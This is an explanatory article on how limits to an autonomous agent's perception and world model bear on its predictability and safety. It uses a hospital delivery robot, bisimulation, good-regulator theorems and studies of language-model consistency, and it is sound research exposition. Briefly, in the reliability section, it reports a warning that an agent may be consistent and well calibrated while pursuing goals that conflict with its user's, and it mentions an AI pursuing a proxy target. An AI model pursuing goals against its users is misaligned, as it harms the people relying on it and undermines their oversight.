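# How limits on perception and world models affect the predictability and safety of autonomous agents

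## Agents, observations and world models

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations of its surroundings and chooses actions to carry out a task. Examples include a robot that carries medicines around a hospital, a driverless taxi, and a program that uses a language model to sort someone's email. An agent's designers must decide how much of the world it observes, and how much of the world it represents when it predicts the effects of its actions.

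One option is to give an agent only the observations and world model its task requires. This may leave the agent fewer ways to surprise the people who rely on it, but it may also misjudge situations its designers left out, and other people may learn to exploit what it cannot detect. The question is when, if ever, such limits make an agent more predictable, and whether they also make it safer. A predictable agent can still be unsafe, as a robot that drives into every puddle at full speed would be.

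### Terms and notation

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a system that acts step by step in a world it observes only in part. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the usual symbols. The *state* sₜ is everything about the world at time t that bears on what happens next. The agent takes an action aₜ and the world moves to a new state, generally with some element of chance:

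sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from" and the bar means "given". The *observation* oₜ is the part of the state, possibly distorted, that reaches the agent:

oₜ ~ p(· | sₜ)

At one extreme, an agent observes the whole state. At the other, every state produces the same observation, so observing tells the agent nothing about which state it is in. Real machines fall in between. *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings* (Schulze, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that rides the lift in a care home for the elderly. When the lift stops at a floor the robot did not select, a passenger may have called it there or the robot may have pressed the wrong button, and the robot cannot tell which. It restarts its button-pressing routine, which is reasonable in either case.

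*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) points out that partial observation limits only the agent, and the next state still depends on the full current state, including the parts the agent doesn't observe. For example, a robot with no moisture sensor can still slip on a wet floor.

A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent turns its observations into actions. It may draw on the whole history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ) of what the agent has observed and done:

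aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

(Zhu's policy also depends on the task, which is fixed here.) In this notation, the *agent* is one side of a loop, oₜ → aₜ → oₜ₊₁ → …, and the world is the other.

The definition allows a policy to choose actions at random, and sometimes this works better than always responding the same way. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a small example in which two states produce the same observation, but the agent must take a different action in each to reach its goal. A policy that always takes the same action after that observation never reaches the goal, while one that picks at random eventually does, with probability one. Limited perception can therefore favour a policy whose individual actions nobody can predict.

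A *world model* is an agent's internal model for predicting the effects of its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it strictly as an approximation p̂ of the true transition probabilities whose error never exceeds some bound ε.

|p̂(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

Here s′ is the state that follows s after action a. Zhu's definition is looser: it includes any learned representation that captures aspects of the environment's structure, state or dynamics to support prediction or decisions, and it allows different models to cover different parts of the world at different levels of detail. It is more useful for thinking about deliberate limits, because a model with a part left out on purpose may far exceed the strict error bound and still work for its task.

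### Explicit and implicit models

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a world model explicit when the agent can query it directly to simulate future states, as a chess program does when it tries out moves before making one. An implicit model has no separate simulator. Any predictive knowledge the agent has is in its learned representations or its policy, where it shapes behaviour but cannot be used directly to simulate future states.

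Richens and colleagues prove that a large class of agents have a world model even if their designers leave out a simulator. Their proof treats the policy as a black box and gives it a choice between two goals. Suppose that a door opens on nine out of ten presses of its button. A competent agent can either press the button exactly 100 times with the door opening at most k times, or press it exactly 100 times with the door opening more than k times. Each goal requires a different first action, which shows which goal the agent has chosen. The agent should choose the second goal when k is small and the first when k is close to 100. It should switch near k = 90, so an observer can estimate the probability of nine in ten from the switching point. Repeating this for every state and action gives an approximate transition function, which becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at its goals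 and as the goals involve more steps.

The theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but does not show whether the agent uses that model to plan. It does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and the same paper proves that no procedure can extract even a rough model from such an agent's policy. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state. Cifuentes removes this assumption, but only for goals defined in terms of the real state of the world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying state of the world.

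### A delivery robot and three ways to limit it

*Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* describes a field test at Tartu University Hospital in which robots carried samples, such as blood, from the intensive care unit to the laboratory. The route led through two semi-automated doors and a narrow, busy hallway. A similar robot might sense four things: whether the door ahead is open, whether a person is in the way, which of three colours the floor is (one for each department, say), and whether the floor is wet. It would then have 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible observations at any given spot.

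Doors and people clearly matter to the task, and floor colour seems not to. Wet floors are harder to classify, because water makes no difference on most trips but a great deal on a few. *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (2019), a review of a competition for household robots, listed wet floors among the indoor obstacles that nobody had yet addressed.

The designer can shrink this robot's world by giving it fewer inputs. Disconnecting the colour and moisture sensors reduces the 24 possible observations to four. *Laser-Based People Detection and Obstacle Avoidance for a Hospital Transport Robot* (Zheng, Wu and Chen, 2021) describes a robot that was built and tested with a similar limit on its inputs, though for practical reasons. The robot carried cameras, but only its two laser scanners fed the navigation system, and its builders left the cameras for future work.

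However, disconnecting a sensor does not always remove the information it provided. On a slippery floor, a robot's wheels turn faster than its body moves, and this mismatch can be measured. In *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction*, Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026) drove a wheeled robot back and forth over five indoor surfaces, one covered in soapy liquid, and used patterns in this mismatch to identify the surface. Balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the individual surfaces) was 97.1%. A robot in ordinary use would probably do worse, because this preliminary laboratory test used abrupt manoeuvres to provoke slipping and a motion-capture system to help measure the body's speed. Still, a delivery robot with no moisture sensor might learn to respond to water by detecting wheel slip.

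Another kind of limit reduces what the model represents without changing the sensors. The agent still receives the moisture reading, but its model has no variable for water, so p̂ gives the same stopping distance on wet and dry floors. The people detector in Zheng and colleagues' robot labels each laser point as belonging to a person or not. It therefore gives a parked trolley and a wall the same label, although the trolley may soon roll away.

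The designer can also keep everything in the model but represent it in less detail. The delivery robot might represent a person as "someone in this stretch of corridor" and leave out their exact position, speed and walking direction. Zheng and colleagues gave their robot two maps of the same building. The robot uses a fine grid to work out where it is, and a much coarser graph, whose points are places such as doors, junctions and lifts, to plan its route.

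It is useful to distinguish narrower models from coarser ones, because a coarse model of people can still predict that somebody is in the way, which a model without people cannot do. The distinction is partly a matter of degree, since a variable with only one possible value has in effect disappeared. Both limits are harder to impose on an implicit model, because a trained network contains no list of variables from which a designer could delete "water". If the network receives the moisture reading, training may well connect it to braking, whether or not anyone intended this.

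### Limits on action, and the number of parameters

Some restrictions limit what an agent may do without changing what it observes or predicts, which is a good reason to treat at least sensing and actuation (the capacity to act) separately. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) lists limited sensing, memory, computation and actuation as separate items. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, for example, the robot had a top speed of 1 metre per second and could move only a limited distance from its planned path. The delivery robots in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* travel at 2 metres per second along preprogrammed routes. At Tartu, one of the doors opens to an electronic tag, and a robot without the tag could not get through, however well it detected the door.

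Confusing the two kinds of restriction can lead people to credit the wrong one for preventing accidents. The distance a robot needs to stop is proportional to the square of its speed and inversely proportional to the grip of the floor. A robot moving at 1 metre per second on a floor with a quarter of the normal grip therefore needs the same distance to stop as it would at 2 metres per second on a dry floor. If a hospital removes the moisture sensor, lowers the speed limit and then records no accidents on wet floors, the lower speed limit may be the only reason.

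A limited world model is different from a "small model", which usually means one with few parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers, written θ, that training sets inside a network. A policy with a billion parameters might observe only whether the door is open. If it has no memory and never acts at random, it can produce at most two different actions. A short table of rules, however, could respond to all 24 of the robot's possible observations.

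Zheng and colleagues tested a person detector with different views but the same network. The detector classifies a laser point using the other points within a certain radius. Because they resample each neighbourhood to a fixed number of points, a wider radius does not require a larger network. Accuracy still depended on the radius. When it was too small, the neighbourhood held too little information to recognise a person. When it was too large, the neighbourhood included background objects and the detector did worse in new places. Radii between 1.2 and 2 metres worked well.

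### Two intuitions

An agent's policy chooses actions based on its history of observations. If two states of the world have produced the same history, the agent will take the same action in both, or choose among actions with the same probabilities. The arguments for and against limiting an agent's perception and world model both start from this fact.

This is reassuring to people who have to work alongside the robot, because an agent that observes little has little to react to. If the corridor is repainted, a robot that receives no information about colour, directly or indirectly, will drive exactly as it did before. There is also less to test. Over ten steps, the four-sensor robot could receive about 63 trillion different sequences of observations, while the robot that detects only doors and people could receive about a million, which a computer can check one by one. *An in-situ participatory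 approach for assistive robots* describes a hospital robot designed with similar reasoning. It looks for patients who have fallen, but runs this detector only at fixed scanning points in each room, to avoid false alarms on the way there. On this view, every further input might make the agent act at the wrong moment, and gives users more to keep in mind when they try to foresee what it will do (its action predictability, as distinct from outcome predictability, which concerns what happens as a result).

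An agent that lacks a concept cannot respond to what the concept covers. A robot with no representation of water does not slow down for a wet floor, wait for it to dry or call for help, because its model does not distinguish this trip from the hundreds that went well. If its usual speed is unacceptable on the wet floor, the robot has a blind spot, which is a situation, as the robot represents it, that includes at least one real state in which the chosen action is wrong. Such omissions can involve ordinary objects. The builders of the fall-detecting robot added a depth camera to its laser scanner because the laser alone could overlook carts and trolleys, which are common in hospital corridors. A designer who decides in advance what the task requires has to foresee every kind of thing that might matter to it, including things that rarely do.

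## What it means for an agent to be predictable

Predictability depends on the observer as well as the agent. A porter who has worked beside a delivery robot for a year can predict its movements better than a visitor, even though it behaves the same way around both. A definition of predictability therefore has to specify what the observer knows and what they are trying to predict.

Information theory measures uncertainty as *entropy*, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certain event has none. Let A be the agent's next action and K whatever the observer knows beforehand, including anything about the policy. The entropy that remains in the action is

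H(A | K) = −Σₖ P(k) Σₐ P(a | k) log₂ P(a | k)

The inner sum measures how uncertain the action remains once the observer knows a fact k, and the outer sum averages this over everything the observer might know. An agent has high *action predictability* when H(A | K) is low. The definition of *outcome predictability* replaces A with X, a later event that matters to the observer, such as whether the robot slips.

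### The wet floor in bits

Suppose that floors are wet on 2% of trips, and that the observer knows this figure but cannot see the floor. A robot that cannot detect water always drives fast. Assume that it slips on every wet floor and never on a dry one. The observer knows what it will do, so its action has 0 bits of entropy. The outcome has

−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

A second robot detects water and slows down, which in this example always prevents a slip. Perception moves the observer's uncertainty from the outcome to the action. The outcome has 0 bits of uncertainty, while the action has 0.14 bits because the robot slows down on 2% of trips and the observer cannot tell whether this is one of them.

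The total is not conserved, as two further robots show:

| Robot | Entropy of action (bits) | Entropy of outcome (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot detect water, always drives fast | 0 | 0.14 |
| Always detects water and slows down | 0.14 | 0 |
| Detects water on half of wet floors | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Always drives slowly | 0 | 0 |

The robot with the unreliable sensor has a little uncertainty in both columns, and its total is larger than that of either of the first two. The slow robot has none in either column because its actions are limited, but every trip takes longer.

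These figures also depend on what the observer cares about and can see. A laboratory that cares when its samples arrive also faces uncertainty from the robot that slows down on wet floors. But a nurse who can see the puddle can predict with certainty that one of the first two robots will slip and the other will slow down. The second robot's unpredictability therefore comes from what the observer cannot see, and a light on the robot that signals "wet floor" would remove it.

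Entropy does not depend on whether an outcome is good or bad. A robot that slips on 98% of its trips has the same entropy, 0.14 bits, as one that slips on 2%, and a robot that slips every time has zero entropy.

### Counting the cases

An observer who does not know an agent's policy can learn it by testing. If the policy is deterministic, has no memory and reads three binary features, there are 2³ = 8 input cases to check, which takes eight seconds at one test per second. If it reads 20 features, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases, which takes about 12 days at the same rate. Each further feature doubles the time.

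A policy with many inputs may still follow a simple rule. A robot that stops if any of its 20 sensors detects an obstacle is easy to predict for someone who knows the rule. But someone who has only watched the robot doesn't know whether any of the roughly one million possible combinations of sensor readings is an exception.

The number of inputs has less effect on the entropy of a single action. A robot with two speeds has at most one bit of entropy in its choice of speed, however many features it reads. Extra inputs mainly make the policy harder to learn. Even checking all eight cases covers only the robot's actions, and their outcomes may still vary because the same input can come from a dry floor one day and a wet floor another.

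### Predictable, explicable and legible plans

Robotics researchers have several words for behaviour that people can follow. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) classifies them by comparing the agent's plan with the plans an observer considers possible. A plan is *explicable* if it is close to what the observer expects, given a known goal. It is *predictable* if the goal and the steps so far leave few ways to complete it. It is *legible* if the steps so far leave few possible goals.

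An agent that crosses a grid and cannot go backwards illustrates the differences between explicable, predictable and legible behavior. When several routes to the goal are equally short, all of them are explicable, because an observer expects the agent to take a short route. Only one of them is predictable after the first step, because the others still leave several ways to continue. In another grid, the agent takes a detour because its protruding arm might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour inexplicable, but can foresee the rest of it once the agent has set off. Legibility matters when the observer doesn't know the goal. The best first step is then one that would make sense for only one of the candidate goals.

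Legibility concerns uncertainty about the agent's goal, H(goal | K), while predictability concerns uncertainty about its plan given the goal, H(plan | goal, K). The taxonomy, however, uses the number of remaining possibilities and does not weight them by probability. Chakraborti and colleagues also note that the observer may be wrong about the agent's goal. An agent may behave as expected because the same behaviour serves a different goal, so accurate predictions do not show that the observer has understood the agent.

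Their framework assumes that the effects of actions are certain, whereas *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) allows for chance and for an observer who sees only part of what happens. At each step the observer bets on either the agent's next action or the next state, and the agent receives a penalty equal to the probability that a rational bet fails. In the wet-floor example, bets on the first robot's speed never fail, and bets on whether it will slip fail 2% of the time. For the second robot, bets on speed fail 2% of the time and bets on slipping never fail. This agrees with the entropy calculation. However, the agents in this second framework know the full state and what the observer has seen, and they use this knowledge to choose actions that are easier to guess. An agent with limited perception may not know when it is about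 to surprise someone.

### Reliability and safety

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides the reliability of language-model agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It calls an agent predictable if the agent's stated confidence matches its results, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks it claims to be 80% confident about. An agent whose actions nobody can foresee can be predictable by this standard, as long as it reports its odds of success correctly.

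Their measure of consistency is closer to predictability. They run each task several times, record the success rate p̂, and compute (2p̂ − 1)². An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A consistent agent can therefore be useless, but its users will know which tasks not to give it.

In the same scheme, safety depends on how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They also warn that an agent may be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with its user's.

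### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Testing covers only situations a tester thinks of and can set up. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what an observer can conclude about an agent's decisions in an environment where nobody has observed it.

They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a causal world model, which represents how variables influence one another and therefore what would happen if someone intervened. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every decision in the training environment. Finally, they assume that the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model. The observer has data on the agent's circumstances, its decisions and the resulting utility. These data must include every available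 decision, so the agent must have tried each one.

Many models may fit such data. The observer can rule out a decision d* only if some other decision d has higher expected utility under every model that fits. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if only one decision remains.

The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood-pressure status. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. After training, the AI will treat people who take a second drug, which gives all of them this status.

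Treatment 1 may not be the better choice, even though it looks like it, because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond once the drug has changed their status. If treatment 1 fails for all of them and treatment 0 works for all of them, treatment 1 succeeds for 40% of all patients and treatment 0 for 20% + 60% = 80%, so treatment 1 is worse by 0.4. In the opposite case, treatment 0 succeeds for 20% and treatment 1 for everyone, so treatment 0 is worse by 0.8. Since either treatment could be worse, the observer cannot rule out either. Bellot and colleagues confirm this by constructing two models that produce identical training data but in which different treatments are better after the intervention.

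When the outcome is simply success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and there is no further context to consider, the smallest possible advantage of d over d* is

min Δ = P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d*(z, Y = 0) − 1

Here z is the condition the intervention imposes, and the subscript is the decision taken. The observer can rule out d* only if this number is positive. Neither probability can be larger than the share of training cases in which z occurred. So if the agent's decisions do not affect z, the observer can rule out any decision only if z occurred in more than half of the agent's training cases.

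This condition is severe for the delivery robot. If 2% of floors were wet while the observer watched, and a burst pipe now keeps the floor wet all the time, the bound is at best 0.02 + 0.02 − 1 = −0.96. A value of −1 would mean that the data contain no information. The bound is this low, even though the observer has seen the robot on wet floors, because it allows for hidden causes. If cleaners wet the floor only at night, when the corridors are empty, the results of driving slowly at night may not hold for a leak at midday. For the medical AI, Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds become tighter if the observer can rule out some of these hidden causes.

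Data from several environments also narrow the range. But if the observer knows only that some part of the environment will change, but not how, the bounds are always −1 and the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen. Knowing the new distribution of the agent's inputs can restore some information, though in the medical example it still does not rule out either treatment.

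The figure of −0.4 also depends on assumptions that can fail. It falls to roughly −0.55 if the AI's model is wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). It falls to −0.64 if the AI pursues a proxy for patients' health that is present in at least 90% of the cases where the real target is, and to −1 if the proxy has no known link to the target.

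These results apply only to an agent that knows about the change and works out a new best decision. As with the repainted corridor, the change does not affect the observations of a robot with a fixed policy and no way to detect water, so the robot will drive as fast on the permanently wet floor as it did before and slip on every trip.

### Language-model size and consistency

If limited world models make agents more predictable, smaller language models might behave more consistently than larger ones. Early evidence gave this idea some support. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that questions people consider easy are also easier for language models. But larger models with more training to follow instructions had no range of easy questions that they answered without error, so users could not assume an answer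 was correct just because the question was easy.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask more directly whether models fail in the same way each time. They usually give a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1, its mistakes have no consistent direction.

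Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence on a general-knowledge test fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but on hard questions bias fell faster with size than variance did.

The length of a model's reasoning had a clearer effect. In tests of science questions, programming and safety-related choices, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because among answers to the same question, those with longer-than-usual reasoning were more incoherent, although accuracy was similar. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent can rarely undo an action in the world and try again.

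*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the paper's experiments. It also objects to the paper's measure of error-incoherence, because a model that almost never errs can score close to 1 if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent.

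In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, members of the research team accepted the point about the broken model, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They maintained that the effect of task length is very robust but called the effect of size complex. One reply cited two settings in which incoherence clearly rises with intelligence. One was a survey of people's impressions of animals, organisations, well-known people and AI models, and the other used networks trained to imitate a simple optimisation procedure. For actual language models, the evidence on size is mixed.

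Rabanser and colleagues tested newer systems, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, and where possible removed the deliberate randomness from the models' choice of words. The models still often succeeded at a task in one run and failed in another. They tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order, which makes the next action harder to predict than the overall mix of actions.

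Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size, and the most capable model from each developer broke the fewest rules. Larger models were therefore often safer but less consistent. The study covers only two sets of tasks, each with one way of connecting the models to their tools, and another language model judged the safety violations.

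These results are only loosely related to the size of a world model. The number of parameters limits how much a network can store, but the subjects it covers also depend on its training data. A larger network may use its extra parameters to represent the same subjects more accurately or to learn more ways of solving a task. Hägele and colleagues describe size as an "imperfect proxy for intelligence", and intelligence is also different from the size of a world model. They gave all the Qwen3 models the same questions, so perception did not vary. On science questions that required similar amounts of reasoning, error-incoherence was nearly identical across model sizes, even though the larger models answered more accurately. To test the effect of a bounded world model, an experimenter would have to keep the network's size fixed and change what the network observes or represents.

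## How much of the world a task requires

To limit an agent to what its task requires, a designer must first know what that is. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) considers this problem for simulated worlds in which developers test AI agents. A simulation for a simple robot could include the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, but most of this would concern places the robot cannot reach and details that don't affect it. The simulation needs only the variables that affect the results of the robot's actions, in enough detail to predict how those variables change.

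We can state exactly how much of the world a task requires by asking which states a model can merge into one. A mapping that merges states is an *abstraction*, and the conditions for an acceptable abstraction can be stricter or looser.

### Same rewards and same transitions

Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, a number that records how well this step serves the task. A designer can merge two states s₁ and s₂ without loss if, for every action a and every merged group of states C,

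r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a)

Σ p(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ p(s′ | s₂, a), where both sums run over all s′ in C

Researchers call this condition *bisimulation*. The two states must give the same rewards and be equally likely to lead to each group of states, but they can differ in how likely they are to lead to any individual state within a group.

The groups are defined in terms of one another, so in practice a designer finds them by repeated splitting. The designer starts by grouping all states that have the same rewards, then splits any group whose members have different chances of moving to some other group, and continues until no group needs splitting.

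The delivery robot's 24 combinations of door, person, floor colour and water can serve as states. Suppose the robot gains points for moving forward and loses points for slipping or hitting someone, and floor colour doesn't affect whether the next door is open, the way is clear or the floor is wet. States that differ only in floor colour then satisfy both equations, so the 24 states reduce to eight groups of three. The robot doesn't need to be able to predict the colour of the next stretch of floor, because every group contains all three colours. Wet and dry floors have to stay separate because driving fast has different results on them.

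A variable can fail this test even if no reward depends on it. If red floors mark the busiest department, a robot on a red floor is more likely to meet someone round the next corner. The second equation then fails, and a model that omits floor colour predicts encounters with people less accurately than one that includes it.

Now suppose the colours are lines the robot must follow, turning left at a red line, right at a blue one and going straight on at a green one. The reward for turning left now depends on colour, so the first equation fails and the robot needs the sensor reading it could ignore in the first task. If the colours are equally common and unrelated from one junction to the next, a robot that ignores them chooses correctly one time in three, and gets through four junctions without a mistake on average once in 81 trips.

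Rosas and colleagues use a version of bisimulation that compares outcomes, which may include the agent's observations as well as its rewards. If the robot still has its colour sensor, a simulation without colour would not reproduce the sensor's readings, even if the task doesn't need them. A model for testing an agent may therefore have to be larger than the model the agent needs for its task.

### Same best action

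An agent that only has to act well can merge more states than this. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The agent can merge two states if the same action has the highest Q* in both.

Suppose the delivery robot should stop whenever the door is closed or someone is in the way, and otherwise drive fast if the floor is dry and slowly if it is wet. Six of the eight groups then merge into one "stop" group, which leaves three groups in total. The robot loses no reward, but it can no longer predict how long it will have to wait, because it cannot tell a closed door from a person in the way. It would also need new groups if its users wanted it to ask people to step aside. With the original eight groups, it could take on any new task that concerns only doors, people and water.

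Merging states by their best action is also difficult in practice, because a designer has to know the best action in every state and usually needs a more detailed model to work this out. The smaller model may therefore save no effort during design, although it does save effort when the robot runs.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to compare whole environments. Two environments are *control-equivalent* if they have the same near-optimal actions in every state, for every goal under consideration. Environments that are not control-equivalent may still share an action that is good enough in both. For example, if a slow delivery is acceptable, the robot can always drive slowly and ignore whether the floor is wet.

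| What merged states have in common | Groups for the delivery robot | What the robot loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | 8 | Nothing, for this task |
| Best action | 3 | Ability to predict how long it will wait |
| An acceptable action | 2 | The same, and time on dry floors |

Grouping states by shared acceptable actions is less convenient, because a state may share one action with a second state and a different action with a third, while the second and third share none. A designer therefore has to check that each group has at least one action acceptable in all its states.

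### Savage's small worlds

The decision theorist L. J. Savage discussed the same problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Nobody can consider every way a choice might affect the rest of their life, so people reason about a *small world*, in which each state stands for many states of the "grand world". In one example, a man chooses between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his money. He may treat owning the convertible as a definite outcome, although how much he enjoys it will depend on the weather, repairs and much else. A consequence in the small world is therefore an act with uncertain results in the grand world.

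Savage wanted a small world to give the same probabilities as the grand world. He found that a small world could obey all his rules for consistent choice and still give different probabilities. He thought this would rarely mislead anyone, but admitted he could not give a usable test for detecting it.

A small world can leave out facts that matter to the delivery robot's task. Suppose cleaners prop the door open while they mop. A small world that contains only the door treats "driving through" as one consequence, but driving through is worse when the door is open, because the floor is probably wet. Bisimulation avoids this problem by comparing rewards and transitions in the full set of states, but a designer can do this only after listing those states.

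Savage also proved that a person whose choices follow his rules acts as if they had definite probabilities and values, but he did not prove that the probabilities are correct. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to assign a world model and a set of values even to an agent that acts at random. Finding out what a successful agent must know about the real world requires an argument that starts from its success.

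### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument of this kind is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. The paper's theorem is that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be a model of the system it regulates. This is narrower than the title, which suggests that the result holds for every successful regulator.

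In the theorem, a regulator is more successful when the outcome has less entropy. Suppose a regulator chooses at random between two responses to the same state of the system. If the responses lead to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy by always choosing the one whose outcome is already more common. If they lead to the same outcome, the random choice is unnecessary, and the simplest regulator would not make it. The response of the simplest, most successful regulator is therefore a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

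Richens and colleagues object that the function may be constant. The delivery robot that always drives slowly would then count as a model of the floor, even though it responds to every floor the same way. Low entropy also does not show that the outcome is good.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that observe only part of their surroundings. An agent is a good regulator, relative to a set of good conditions such as "the robot is upright", if there is a set of combined agent and environment states that all fall within those conditions, and the agent and environment never leave this set once they are in it.

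Each internal state of the agent occurs in this set alongside certain states of the environment. An observer can treat the list of those environment states as what the agent believes while it is in that internal state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these lists change over time as a careful reasoner's beliefs would. Each new observation rules out the states that could not have produced it. The reasoner may forget something, but never excludes a state that is still possible. The proof covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

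The theorem is more general than the original because it allows the model to be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator because it keeps a door open, but it has only one internal state. The belief attributed to it is always "the door is in one of the positions in which I can hold it". A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has a model that changes with the evidence. Conant and Ashby concluded that designing a regulator must begin with building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject this conclusion because the theorem applies whether or not the regulator's model ever changes.

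Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), sets a minimum on the number of responses a regulator needs. If there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and any one response has a different outcome for each disturbance, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R. With three line colours and only one response, a robot at a junction ends up in three different places relative to its destination. To reach the destination every time, it needs at least three responses and has to match them to the colours.

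The law sets no such minimum when one response works for several disturbances. For example, driving slowly prevents slips on both wet and dry floors. The variety an agent needs therefore depends on what its actions can do as well as on how much the world varies.

### How goals reveal an agent's model

Doorstops and slow robots succeed at one fixed task. Richens and colleagues get a much stronger result by requiring an agent to succeed at many goals.

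A goal consists of one or more conditions, each of which must hold now, at the next step or eventually. The conditions may have a fixed order, and a goal may include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal could be either to complete each step of a repair or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.

The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

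P(success | agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × max P(success)

Here δ limits the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best achievable performance. If the best possible robot completes a repair 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must complete it at least 72% of the time. The world must also have a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other.

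In the earlier example of the door, an observer estimates the probability p that a press opens it from the point at which the robot switches between two goals. Let X be the number of times the door opens in N presses. The robot's first action commits it to one of the goals, X ≤ k or X > k, and the best achievable chances of success are

P(X ≤ k) and P(X > k)

Both follow from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in repeated independent trials. A perfect agent always chooses the more likely goal, so it switches when k reaches the median of X, which is close to pN. An agent with δ = 0.1 may choose the less likely goal, but only if that goal's probability is at least 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. Its switching point, k*, must therefore be close to the median, so k*/N is an estimate of p.

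Each press adds two conditions to the goal, one for pressing the button and one for the result. The first action adds another, so N presses give a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For δ = 0.1, two depths give the following limits:

| Goal depth n | Repetitions N | Largest error when p = 0.9 | Largest error when p = 0.02 |
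|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.066 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.015 |

The limit falls with the square root of the depth, so an observer needs four times as many repetitions to halve it. Less reliable agents also have to know a lot if their goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent may fail at most of the goals the best agent could achieve, but nine times as many repetitions give the same limits as in the table.

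The last column matters more for safety. If an event happens 2% of the time, an agent that is competent only up to depth 11 may treat it as impossible, because an estimate of zero is within the error limit. Even at depth 201, the estimate could be off by about three-quarters of the true probability. Richens and colleagues note that agents with short or imperfectly achieved goals don't need to learn rare transitions, which may include a slip on a wet floor.

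### The experiment and later extensions

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then used a simpler version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

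For goals of depth 10, the average error fell from 0.171 with the least training to 0.066 with the most. For goals of depth 50, it fell from 0.157 to 0.034. Increasing the depth beyond about 100 made little further difference, and the error of the best-trained agents levelled off at 0.031. This is probably because deeper goals make it possible to recover an agent's own estimates more precisely, but not to correct mistakes in them.

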